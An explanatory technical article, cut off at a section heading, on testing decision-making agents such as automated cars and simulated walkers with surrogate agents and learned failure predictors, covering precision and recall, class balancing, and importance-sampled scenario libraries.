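# Testing decision-making agents with surrogate models, and the gap between the surrogate and the real agent

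## Why testing agents needs a surrogate

A decision-making agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. It may steer a car, keep a robot upright or play one side of a game. Before such a program goes into use, testers want to know where it fails and how often. Good agents fail rarely, so a tester who tries situations at random waits a long time for each failure. Surrogate-based testing shortens the wait by using a surrogate, a stand-in for the agent that is faster to run. The tester builds a surrogate or reuses an existing one, uses it to predict which situations are dangerous, and then tests the real agent in those situations. The surrogate usually comes from another agent, or from an earlier version of the same one, so its predictions may be wrong for the agent being tested.

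The *agent under test* is the agent whose failures the tester wants to find. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons it is hard to test. Its internal design is often unknown, its internal states may be inaccessible, and the range of situations it could meet is vast. In practice, the tester can set up a situation, run the agent and watch the result, but has to treat the agent itself as a black box.

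### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated car is driving on a highway and another car cuts in ahead of it. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes this event with two numbers, both measured at the moment of the cut-in. The range, R, is the distance between the cars. The range rate, Ṙ, is their speed difference, and a value of −10 m/s means the gap is closing by ten metres every second. The pair x = (R, Ṙ) is a *scenario*, a list of parameters that fixes how one test starts. The rest of the test depends on how the automated car responds.

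The tester must also define failure. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) counts an accident whenever the gap between the two cars falls below one metre. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) uses the same two parameters and counts collisions. In both papers, a test returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

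Some cut-ins happen all the time and others almost never. The *natural distribution*, p(x), records how often each scenario occurs in normal use. For Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, it came from 414,770 cut-ins that instrumented cars had recorded in a Michigan road study, with ranges up to 90 m and range rates between −20 and 10 m/s. A typical cut-in in those data happens at about 14 m with both cars at the same speed, which is undemanding. The agent's failure rate m combines the two ingredients:

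$$m = \sum_{x} P(F \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Here P(F | x) is the probability that the agent fails in scenario x. A scenario contributes a lot to m only if it is both dangerous and reasonably common.

### The cost of random testing

The obvious way to estimate m is to copy the road: draw n scenarios from the natural distribution, run the agent in each, and divide the number of failures by n. Each test is then a coin flip that comes up "failure" with probability m, so the estimate has a standard error of √(m(1−m)/n). A confidence interval extends z standard errors to either side, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The usual stopping rule looks at the *relative half-width* b, which is half the width of that interval divided by the estimate. A b of 0.2 means "within 20%, give or take". Solving for n gives

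$$n = \left(\frac{z}{b}\right)^2 \frac{1-m}{m} \approx \frac{(z/b)^2}{m}$$

At b = 0.2, the factor (z/b)² is about 96, so the tester has to see roughly 96 failures, whatever the agent's failure rate. For an agent that fails once in a million scenarios, that takes about 96 million tests. If each simulated cut-in took ten seconds to run, one computer would need thirty years. A thousand computers would need eleven days, which a large company could manage, but that would cover only one version of the software and one type of scenario. Running that many tests with physical cars on a test track would be infeasible.

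Part II of the library study reports how many tests random testing takes on three driving tasks, all with simulated vehicles. The failure rates in the last column are calculated from those counts using the formula above, at 95% confidence, and do not appear in the paper.

| Task | Parameters per scenario | b | Random tests needed | Implied failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-in (accident) | 2 | 0.3 | 96,300 | 4.4 in 10,000 |
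| Highway exit (car misses its exit) | 4 | 0.2 | 660,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Following a car for 30 seconds (accident) | 33 | 0.2 | 18,750,000 | 5 in a million |

In their 2020 paper, Feng and colleagues tested the same simulated car on cut-ins with the stricter b of 0.2. Random testing took 190,000 runs, which implies about 5 accidents per 10,000 cut-ins. It took that many runs even though the car was a poor driver by any practical standard. When they instead drew cut-ins from a set that a surrogate had identified as dangerous, they reached the looser b of 0.3 after 51 tests.

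Testers sample because running every scenario soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. With R in steps of 2 m and Ṙ in steps of 0.4 m/s, there are only 3,420 different cut-ins, so a tester could run them all and weight the results by p(x), provided the outcome does not change much within a step. The car-following task, where the leading car picks one of 31 accelerations every second for half a minute, has something like 10⁴⁹ scenarios. The cut-in is a good example because its two parameters are easy to show on a page, but having so few parameters also makes every method that researchers try on it look better than it would on a larger problem.

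Real failure rates can be very low, as they are on public roads. According to RAND, a research institute, human drivers in the United States had 77 reported injuries and about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account, reports RAND's estimate that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% requires far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles by the formula above.

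Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports a total of about 271 million miles without a human driver across its five cities through June 2026, which is ample for measuring common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, from an independent study of roughly 50 million miles. These rates are per mile and do not convert directly into rates per cut-in. For serious injuries, Waymo's own comparison gives 95% fewer crashes than the human benchmark, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, but three events are too few to estimate the rate itself precisely, since b is about 1.96/√3, or 1.1, an uncertainty as large as the estimate. A safer agent has fewer such events over the same distance, so its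 rate is even harder to estimate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) adds that a software change can mean collecting the evidence again.

### Two things called a surrogate

Testers want to focus on the scenarios in which the agent fails, but they can only learn which those are by testing it. A surrogate provides a guess at which scenarios those are, using fewer resources than testing the agent itself. Researchers use the word "surrogate" for two different things.

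A *surrogate agent* takes the place of the agent under test in the simulator. It drives, walks or plays, and the tester records where it fails. In the cut-in study, Feng and colleagues used a standard car-following formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. They proposed calibrating such models on human driving because very little data from automated cars was public. Yang and colleagues used other trained agents as surrogates. In two multi-agent games, these were a different version of the same agents, and in a walking task, they were agents running different algorithms.

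A *failure predictor* scores a scenario from its parameters, without acting in it. The score, normally between 0 and 1, is for how likely a failure is. Yang and colleagues train a neural network to do this on the surrogate agent's record of successes and failures. Scoring needs no simulation, so the tester can score millions of scenarios and run only the highest-scoring ones. *DreamTest* (2026), on agents that learn by trial and error, uses "surrogate" in this second sense, for a model that replaces test runs with predictions that take less computation.

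The predictor is often trained on data from the surrogate agent, which allows two kinds of error. The predictor may describe the surrogate agent poorly, or it may describe it well but the surrogate agent may fail in different situations from the agent under test. More data from the surrogate agent helps reduce the first error but not the second. The approach therefore assumes, as Feng and colleagues state openly, that different automated cars share some "generic features", such as keeping a safe distance, so that situations that are hard for one tend to be hard for another.

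The *surrogate-to-real gap* is the difference, in each scenario, between the real agent's failure probability and the surrogate's estimate of it. The "real" agent is the one under test, which in most of these experiments is itself a program in a simulator. The separate *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between a simulated run and its real-world counterpart. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) warn that this gap can hide genuine failures or produce spurious ones. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, they compared simulation, two mixed set-ups and a small physical car on matched scenarios and found failures that did not carry over, which even a perfect surrogate would not fix.

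### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers turn to surrogates for two purposes, and a surrogate that serves one well may serve the other badly.

One purpose of testing is to find failures so that developers can fix them. *DreamTest* describes the aim as exposing as many failures as possible before deployment. For this purpose, the tester can use any method of choosing scenarios that finds failures, even one that favors unusual situations, because a failure in an unusual situation is still a fault in the agent. The failures should be varied, however, since a hundred near-identical crashes may have a single cause.

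The other purpose is to estimate m, the failure rate in normal use, perhaps for a regulator or to compare two versions. This estimate depends on how often each scenario occurs naturally. Feng and colleagues give the extreme example of a meteor hitting the car, which is very dangerous but useless for judging a car because it practically never happens. The tester may still run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road, but then has to reweight the results to correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling.

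The effect of a surrogate's blind spots also depends on whether the tester is searching for failures or estimating their rate. Suppose the surrogate wrongly rates a whole region of cut-ins as safe. A tester searching for failures misses the ones in that region but keeps all the others found. A tester estimating the failure rate who never samples the region will report a rate that is too low, and can't tell from the data that it is wrong.

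### Scoring a failure predictor

Before relying on a predictor, a tester needs to know how good it is, and the most familiar measure, accuracy, is close to worthless here. Take 100,000 cut-ins drawn from the natural distribution and an agent that fails in 50 of them, about the rate of the simulated car above. Suppose a predictor flags 300 scenarios as failures, with these (invented) results:

| | Agent fails | Agent succeeds | Total |
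| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,680 | 99,700 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The predictor gets 30 plus 99,680 of the 100,000 scenarios right, so its accuracy is 99.71%. A predictor that never flags anything is useless, yet its accuracy is higher, at 99.95%.

*Precision* is the share of flagged scenarios that are real failures, here 30 out of 300, or 10%. A tester who runs the flagged scenarios therefore finds one failure every ten tests on average, compared with one every two thousand with random testing. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the predictor flags, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. A tester who runs only the flagged scenarios will miss the other 20 failures.

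Precision and recall both depend on the threshold the tester chooses for the predictor's score, above which a scenario is flagged. A lower threshold catches more failures but usually lets in more false alarms, so recall goes up while precision tends to fall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and *average precision* (AP) is the area under it; some papers call it AUPRC. The tester computes AP by ranking all scenarios by score, recording the precision at each real failure, and taking the mean. If three failures rank first, fourth and tenth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and AP is 0.6. A perfect ranking, with every failure above every non-failure, has an AP of 1.

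A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the test set's failure rate, so an AP value means little without that rate. In one of the games that Yang and colleagues use, three pursuers have to catch a prey within a time limit, and a predictor trained on a different version of the pursuers starts with an AP of 0.0807. That would be about 160 times the AP of a random ranking if 0.05% of the test scenarios ended in failure, but only about twice if 4% did.

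To measure AP in this experiment, Yang and colleagues collected 200,000 test results from the agent under test. This is practical in a simulated game that takes few resources to run. Testers whose agents are more demanding have to judge the predictor from far fewer runs, because they use a surrogate to avoid running that many tests.

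## Training a model to predict failures

A failure predictor is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two groups. To train one, the tester runs a surrogate agent in many scenarios, labels each scenario 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it succeeded, and fits the classifier to the results. The classifier's output for a new scenario is that scenario's failure score. Researchers call this *offline* training because it happens before the agent under test has run.

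### A typical recipe

Yang and colleagues trained predictors in this way for three simulated tasks. One is the game in which three pursuers chase a prey. The positions of the pursuers, the prey and two obstacles make 12 numbers per frame, and the researchers joined the first five frames into one list of 60 to capture how the agents interact with their surroundings. They built the input the same way for a second game, in which three agents have to reach three landmarks without colliding. In the third task, a two-legged walker crosses pits, stumps and grass, and the input is 10 numbers that set the length of each stretch of terrain. The predictor can score a new walker scenario without any simulation, but in either game it needs a simulation of the first five frames, about a tenth of a full game.

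The surrogate agents supplied a million labelled scenarios for each game and half a million for the walker. Yang and colleagues used three fifths of each set to fit the model, one fifth to adjust its settings and one fifth to test it.

Their classifier is a neural network with four hidden layers of 256 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and the last unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The network has roughly 200,000 adjustable weights. Training went through the data 100 times, changing the weights a little at each step to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*. For a scenario x with label y and score f(x), this is

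$$L = -\,y\log f(x) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)$$

The loss is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and very large when the score is near 0 for a failure or near 1 for a success.

This loss is why a tester can hope to read the score as a probability. An agent may fail a given scenario on some runs and succeed on others, because its actions or surroundings involve chance. If it fails a fraction q of the time, the average loss is −q log f − (1−q) log(1−f), which is lowest when the score f equals q. With enough data, drawn at natural rates, the score would therefore be close to the surrogate agent's true failure probability.

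### When failures are rare

In practice there are seldom enough failures for that. The simulated car in the cut-in study failed in about 5 of every 10,000 scenarios, and at that rate a set of 600,000 training scenarios would contain about 300 failures. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and with 256 scenarios per batch, 88% of batches would contain no failures. Learning to separate failures from successes would also reduce the average loss by at most about 0.004, because a network that gives every scenario a score of 0.0005 already has a loss that low. For comparison, a network that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

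Yang and colleagues call this problem the "curse of rarity" and consider it especially severe when successes outnumber failures by more than a million to one. At that ratio, their largest data set would contain about one failure.

The common remedy is *class balancing*. Yang and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of failures and successes. With 300 failures and 599,700 successes, each failure then comes up about 2,000 times as often as each success. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, left the batches alone and changed the loss, multiplying each example's loss by a weight that depends on its class:

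$$w_c = \frac{N}{2\,n_c}$$

Here N is the number of examples and n_c is the number in class c. In a set of 10,000 runs with 200 failures, a failure has a weight of 25 and a success a weight of 0.51, so one failure counts as much as 49 successes. On average, training with these weights updates the network in the same direction as training with balanced batches.

Balancing gives failures more weight in training, but it can't add new ones. A network that sees the same few hundred failures thousands of times may memorise them without learning what they have in common. Biagiola and Tonella had about 200 failures for each of three agents, and their classifiers were weak on held-out data. Precision was 24% and recall 17% for an agent that parks a car, 25% and 12% for one that drives a car around a track, and 62% and 48% for a walking humanoid. They had chosen the models with the highest precision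 among those with at least 10% recall, because they wanted predictions to guide a search and could accept missing some failures.

More data doesn't always solve the problem either. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each task on the tested agent's own runs, which removes any mismatch between agents. Average precision was 0.668 in the landmark game but only 0.151 in the pursuit game and 0.214 for the walker.

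### What balancing does to the score

Balancing changes what the score means. Suppose the surrogate agent fails in a fraction m of all scenarios. Failures should make up a fraction m of the training examples, but after balancing they make up half, and successes shrink from 1 − m to a half. In a scenario whose true failure probability is q, the network therefore learns from a mixture in which failures are too common, and its best possible score f satisfies

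$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{1-m}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The fraction q/(1−q) is the *odds* of failure, the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. Balancing multiplies the odds by (1−m)/m. If the agent fails in 2% of scenarios, that factor is 0.98/0.02, or 49. A scenario with a 2% chance of failure has odds of 1 to 49, which balancing raises to 1 to 1, so its score is 0.5. The table gives the ideal score for other cases.

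| True failure probability | Score if 2% of all scenarios fail | Score if 0.05% of all scenarios fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.9995 |

A score of 0.5 thus means that a scenario is as risky as the average one. Yang and colleagues usually use 0.5 as the cut-off for choosing what to test. If the network is accurate, the chosen scenarios are riskier than average, but the agent may still handle most of them.

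The order of the scenarios stays the same, since a higher q always gives a higher f. Average precision depends only on this order, so balancing does no harm to a tester who only wants to run the highest-scoring scenarios first. For this reason, *DreamTest*, which also oversamples failures in training, uses its scores only for ranking.

The distortion matters once the score goes into a calculation. In the right-hand column, scenarios with failure probabilities of 10% and 50% have almost the same score. A tester who multiplied the scores by how often each scenario occurs would treat the two as equally dangerous. It is possible to undo the effect by solving the formula for q:

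$$q = \frac{m f}{m f + (1-m)(1-f)}$$

This correction requires m. The tester can get the surrogate agent's m from its record, but the m of the agent under test is often what the tests are meant to find. The correction also doesn't fix the network's other errors, which can be large when the network is trained on few failures.

### Learning from weaker agents

Balancing doesn't help if the record contains hardly any failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind proposed a way around this that later work on learned failure predictors has built on. They had trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Training took roughly 300,000 runs, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Collecting enough falls to train a classifier would have taken far more runs than training the agent did.

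Agents that learn by trial and error, however, fail often early in training, and the training process records those failures. Uesato and colleagues trained their predictor on these records, which required no extra runs. They called the method a *continuation approach* because it learns from weaker agents and applies what it learns to the strong one. The predictor takes as input the scenario and a description θ of the agent that was acting at the time. This description includes how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random variation the training process was adding to its actions.

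They explain why this should work with a simplified case. Suppose the failure probability is a product of two factors:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g(x) is how hard the scenario is and h(θ) is how weak the agent is. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the finished one, the same number of runs yields 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The finished agent's h is still hard to learn, but an error in h multiplies all of that agent's scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of scenarios or the result of any sampling scheme that uses only the relative sizes of the scores.

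The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related scenarios. The product formula doesn't describe real agents exactly, and a network can learn some of the ways the pattern of failures changes during training. But if the finished agent fails in scenarios that its earlier versions handled well, the record contains no examples of those failures. Uesato and colleagues accept that the approach is insufficient in that case.

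#### The experiments

They tested the idea on two tasks. In the driving task, 12 numbers set the shape of a track in a racing simulator, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, the scenario is a starting pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. They left out early training, when the agents failed at almost everything, and kept the last 150,000 runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

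The driving predictor was a small neural network with four layers of 32 units. Failures of the humanoid were so scarce that the researchers chose a model that compares each new pose with the 32 most similar poses in the record:

$$f(x) = \frac{b + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{failures}} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i}$$

The weight w_i increases with the similarity between the i-th recorded pose and the new pose, and b is a learned constant. If no recorded pose resembles the new one, the weights are close to zero and the score approaches b/(2b), or one half. That is extremely high for an agent that falls once in 110,000 runs, so a tester using this model tries unfamiliar poses instead of assuming they are safe.

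To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of scenarios from the natural distribution (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), runs the agent in the one with the highest score, and repeats with a new batch until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues compared this with random testing and with replaying the scenarios in which the agent had failed during training. The table gives the expected number of runs needed to find one failure, taking the median over five agents for each task.

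| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying training failures | no failure found | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving, predictor against random | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The reduction ranged from 65-fold to 250-fold for the driving agents and from 2,100-fold to 3,800-fold for the humanoids. Replay was a strong baseline for most of the humanoids, but it found no failures for one of them, because that agent had learned to cope with every pose that had once made it fall. In the driving task, the agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test. This left replay with fewer than 20 training tracks from the natural distribution, and none of those produced a failure.

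The time savings were smaller, since training the predictor takes time too. A random search took 77 hours on average to find one humanoid failure. Training the predictor took 70 minutes and searching with it took 6, which together is 61 times faster. For driving, the search went from 2.7 hours to about 6 minutes, or 27 times faster. The gain would grow if the tester looked for more failures, because the predictor only has to be trained once.

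#### Estimating the failure rate

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. The variance of such an estimate depends on how often the tester draws each scenario. If r(x) is the probability of drawing scenario x, the part of the variance that the tester can control is

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\, f(x)}{r(x)}$$

This sum is smallest when r(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The square root appears because the outcome of a scenario is partly random. Sampling this way puts more tests in scenarios where the agent seldom fails than sampling in proportion to p(x)f(x) would. A failure in one of these scenarios carries a large weight in the final estimate, so sampling them too rarely makes the estimate unstable.

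The goal was to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 11,000 runs for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid, and the predictor reduced these to 750 and 15,000. These reductions, of 14 and 34 times, are far smaller than the 198 and 3,100 times for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover all the places where the agent fails. The researchers checked the estimates against random tests of 5 million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, which gave independent evidence that the predictor hadn't missed a large share of the failures.

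Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the estimate from the random tests if they find at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone. It offers little protection against a poor predictor when failures are so rare that random testing finds none.

Another experiment compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so a developer had no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version more than three times as robust as the one they chose using random testing. Later versions weren't always safer than earlier ones.

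The results support the assumption about related failures, but the conditions were favourable because the weak agents were earlier versions of the agent under test, with the same design, learning the same task. Testers still have to judge how much of the record to use. Older runs contain more failures, but those failures are less like the finished agent's. Biagiola and Tonella applied the same idea in a testing tool called INDAGO, which searches for high-scoring scenarios, and tried nine cut-offs for each agent. They got the best classifier for the parking agent by leaving out the first 50% of the record, and the best one for the humanoid by leaving out only the first 10%. Some of the remaining labels may also be out of date by the end of training.

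### Choosing a type of model

Neural networks are the most common failure predictors, but older statistical models can do the same job. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how failure depends on the scenario.

A *neural classifier* can represent almost any pattern of failures, including sharp boundaries and small isolated regions, but it needs many examples to learn the right one.

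A *regression on severity* predicts how close the agent came to failing, while a classifier predicts only whether it failed. Every run, including the successful ones, then provides some information about severity. Biagiola and Tonella recommend this when there are too few failures to train a classifier. They used it after training some agents on easier versions of their tasks, which left only 17 failures in the parking record and 13 in the driving record. The method relies on near-misses happening in the same places as failures, and it requires a measure of how close a run came to failure. For driving, they used the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. For parking, they used the length of the run because they took a long manoeuvre as a sign of difficulty. Run length does not capture a near-collision if the car still parks quickly.

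A *polynomial model* assumes that risk follows a smooth formula made of the scenario's parameters and their products. With the 47 numbers that describe the humanoid's starting state, a formula with products of up to two parameters has 1,176 terms. It can represent a joint angle being dangerous when another joint is moving fast, but it is poor at capturing a small pocket of failures in an otherwise safe region.

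*Kriging*, also known as Gaussian process regression, predicts the outcome of a scenario from the outcomes of similar ones, giving more weight to closer matches. It assumes that risk changes gradually between scenarios, and it estimates from the data the typical distance over which risk changes. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, which helps in deciding what to test next. The computation it needs rises steeply with the number of examples, and *DreamTest* limited it to 2,000 or 3,000.

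A *radial basis function network* places a set of centres among the scenarios and predicts failure by adding up a contribution from each centre that shrinks with distance from it. This suits failures that form a few rounded clusters. With dozens of parameters, most scenarios are far from every centre, so the model's predictions for them are not very informative.

*DreamTest* compares all five models on the three tasks that INDAGO used, with ten different splits of the data into training and test sets. The test labels come from rerunning the finished agent. The table shows each model's mean AP. A random ranking would have an AP of about the failure rate, which is in the last row.

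| Model | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural classifier | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Regression on severity | 0.030 | 0.132 | 0.204 |
| Polynomial | 0.049 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Kriging | 0.048 | 0.148 | 0.247 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.236 |
| Failure rate | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |

The polynomial has the highest score on two tasks and the neural classifier on the third. The polynomial may lead on the humanoid task because the starting states all lie close to one standing pose, and a simple formula can approximate most smooth patterns over such a small range. Regression on severity comes last on every task, but Biagiola and Tonella recommend it for records with few failures, and each record here contains more than a hundred. All five models are better than random ranking and far from a perfect score of 1. *DreamTest* reports higher averages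 on all three tasks for its own model, which predicts how a run unfolds as well as how it ends.

Second-hand evidence from INDAGO-NEXUS, an extension of INDAGO that looks for varied failures, supports the same conclusion. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) used only a neural classifier in it. *DreamTest* reports that a later version of that paper, posted in May 2026, evaluated five types of model on the same three tasks and found that the best one depends on the environment.

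A tester can respond to this by fitting several models and keeping the one that does best on held-out runs. The neural classifier in *DreamTest* took less than ten minutes to train, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of failures. The parking record has 132 failures, or about 26 per test set. The neural classifier's AP had a standard deviation of 0.041 across splits, more than three times its lead of 0.012 over the polynomial. Another model could easily have come first with a different set of splits.

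## Building a scenario library from predicted failures

A tester can use failure scores to find scenarios that look dangerous, but still has to decide how often to run each one and how to turn the results into a failure rate for normal use. In 2019 and 2020, Feng and colleagues developed a method for doing both with automated cars. The tester uses a surrogate to pick a *scenario library*, draws most tests from it, and then corrects the results for having run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in normal use. Their surrogate is a simulated driver, which they run in each scenario to see whether it crashes. A learned failure predictor can replace the simulated driver if its scores are true probabilities, so a tester who trained the predictor on balanced data has to convert its scores to true probabilities first.

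### Criticality

The method ranks scenarios by their *criticality*:

$$V(x) = P(S \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here S is a failure of the surrogate agent, P(S | x) is its probability in scenario x, and p(x) is the scenario's natural frequency. Suppose the surrogate always crashes in a cut-in that happens once in a billion, and crashes 10% of the time in a cut-in that happens once in 100,000. Multiplying probability by frequency gives criticalities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, so the more common cut-in is a thousand times more critical. A tester who considered only the probability of a crash would choose the rarer one.

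Feng and colleagues took the idea of criticality from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that rates a risk by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation comes up and how well the driver can control it. Their measure leaves out severity, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a fatal crash unless the tester defines failure more narrowly.

Adding up V(x) over all scenarios gives the surrogate's own failure rate, m_S. Dividing V(x) by that rate gives, by Bayes' rule,

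$$\frac{V(x)}{m_S} = P(x \mid S)$$

This is the share of the surrogate's failures that happen in scenario x. A tester could get the same shares by letting the surrogate drive in normal traffic for a very long time and recording its crashes. Sampling in proportion to criticality amounts to testing the real car in scenarios drawn from that record.

### Selecting the scenarios

The library contains every scenario whose criticality is above a threshold γ. Feng and colleagues set it at

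$$\gamma = \frac{c\,m_S}{N}$$

where N is the number of possible scenarios and c is a constant of at least 1. With c = 1, a scenario gets in if it accounts for more than an even share of the surrogate's failures. For the cut-in task, with 3,420 scenarios, that share is 1/3,420, or about 0.03%. A larger c makes the library smaller but weakens the guarantee on how many tests the method will need.

When a task has too many scenarios to check one by one, a computer has to search them. Criticality is a poor guide for this search because it is zero almost everywhere, so an optimiser that starts among harmless scenarios has no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues therefore use a different function, which is defined even where the surrogate doesn't crash. For cut-ins, it is the sum of two terms. The first is the shortest *time to collision* during the run, which is how long the cars would take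 to touch if they kept their current accelerations. The second is the distance, in parameter space, between the scenario and the cut-ins that are common on real roads. A low total means a near-miss that isn't too unusual.

The search starts from many random points and moves downhill from each one until it finds critical scenarios. A *flood fill*, the method that paint programs use to colour a connected area, then spreads outwards from each critical scenario, adding neighbouring scenarios until their criticality drops below the threshold. A small pocket of critical scenarios stays out of the library if no search ends in it.

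When testing begins, the tester draws from the library with probability 1 − ε, choosing scenarios in proportion to their criticality. With probability ε, the tester draws from outside it, where every scenario is equally likely. If r(x) is the probability that a test uses scenario x, then

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)\,V(x)/W & \text{inside the library} \\ \varepsilon/(N-N_L) & \text{outside the library} \end{cases}$$

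where W is the total criticality of the library and N_L is the number of scenarios in it. The tests outside the library are there because the surrogate and the real car are different, so the library may be missing some of the real car's failures.

Feng and colleagues recommend ε = 1 − W/m_S, the share of the surrogate's failures that falls outside the library. They used 0.05 for cut-ins, which corresponds to a library that covers 95% of those failures. The formula depends only on the surrogate, so a tester gets the same ε whether the real car drives almost exactly like the surrogate or nothing like it, even though the second case calls for much more exploration.

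### Correcting the failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for the extra dangerous scenarios by giving each result a weight. If test i uses scenario x_i and returns y_i (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{r(x_i)}$$

A scenario that comes up 1,000 times as often in testing as on the road has a weight of 1/1,000. To see that the weights give the right answer on average, take the expected value of a single test. The tester draws x with probability r(x), the car fails with probability P(F | x), and the result counts p(x)/r(x):

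$$\sum_x r(x)\,P(F \mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{r(x)} = \sum_x P(F \mid x)\,p(x) = m$$

The sampling probability r(x) cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, as long as r(x) is above zero wherever the car can fail. If the car can fail in a scenario that the tester never draws, that term drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low. Drawing only from the library therefore gives an unbiased estimate only if the car never fails outside it, which Feng and colleagues don't expect of real cars.

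A small invented example shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose there are four cut-ins:

| Cut-in | Natural frequency | Real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.989 | never crashes |
| B | 0.01 | never crashes |
| C | 0.0008 | always crashes |
| D | 0.0002 | always crashes |

The true crash rate is 0.001. A perfect surrogate crashes only in C and D, as the real agent does, so the tester draws C 80% of the time and D 20%. A crash in C then counts as 0.0008/0.8, or 0.001, and a crash in D counts as 0.0002/0.2, which is also 0.001. Every test gives the true crash rate, so one test would be enough.

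Now suppose the surrogate can handle D. With ε = 0, the tester only runs C, and every test returns 0.0008. The estimate is 20% too low, but because the results are identical, the tester sees no sign of a problem. With ε = 0.05, the tester draws D once in 60 tests. Each crash in D counts 0.012, about 14 times as much as a crash in C, and the average is again 0.001. The average takes many tests to converge, though, because it depends heavily on how often D is drawn.

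#### Variance

The variance tells the tester how many tests the estimate will take. For a car that always responds to the same scenario in the same way, the variance of a single weighted result is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_x \frac{\bigl(P(F \mid x)\,p(x)\bigr)^2}{r(x)} - m^2$$

and the tester needs n = (z/b)²σ²/m² tests for a relative half-width of b. Suppose the surrogate is perfect and the library covers all its failures. Then r(x) = P(F | x)p(x)/m, and each term in the sum becomes m·P(F | x)p(x). The terms add up to m·m, which cancels with m², so the variance is zero. In practice it would be slightly higher, because the tester still spends a few tests outside the library.

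If the car's response is partly random, P(F | x) in the numerator is no longer squared, and the best sampling rule is the square-root rule of Uesato and colleagues. Some variance then remains even with a perfect surrogate, because the car can respond differently to the same scenario.

When the car has no failures outside the library and ε is zero, Feng and colleagues show that the variance can also be written as

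$$\sigma^2 = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2}{r(x)}\left(P(F \mid x) - \frac{m}{W}\,P(S \mid x)\right)^2$$

The term in brackets is the surrogate-to-real gap after scaling the surrogate's failure probabilities by a constant. A surrogate does harm by getting the *relative* danger of scenarios wrong, so one that crashes exactly twice as often as the car in every scenario would do none. If the car and the surrogate are both deterministic, each scenario's failure probability is 0 or 1 and scaling can't correct a mismatch, so zero variance requires them to crash in exactly the same scenarios.

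### One library for many cars

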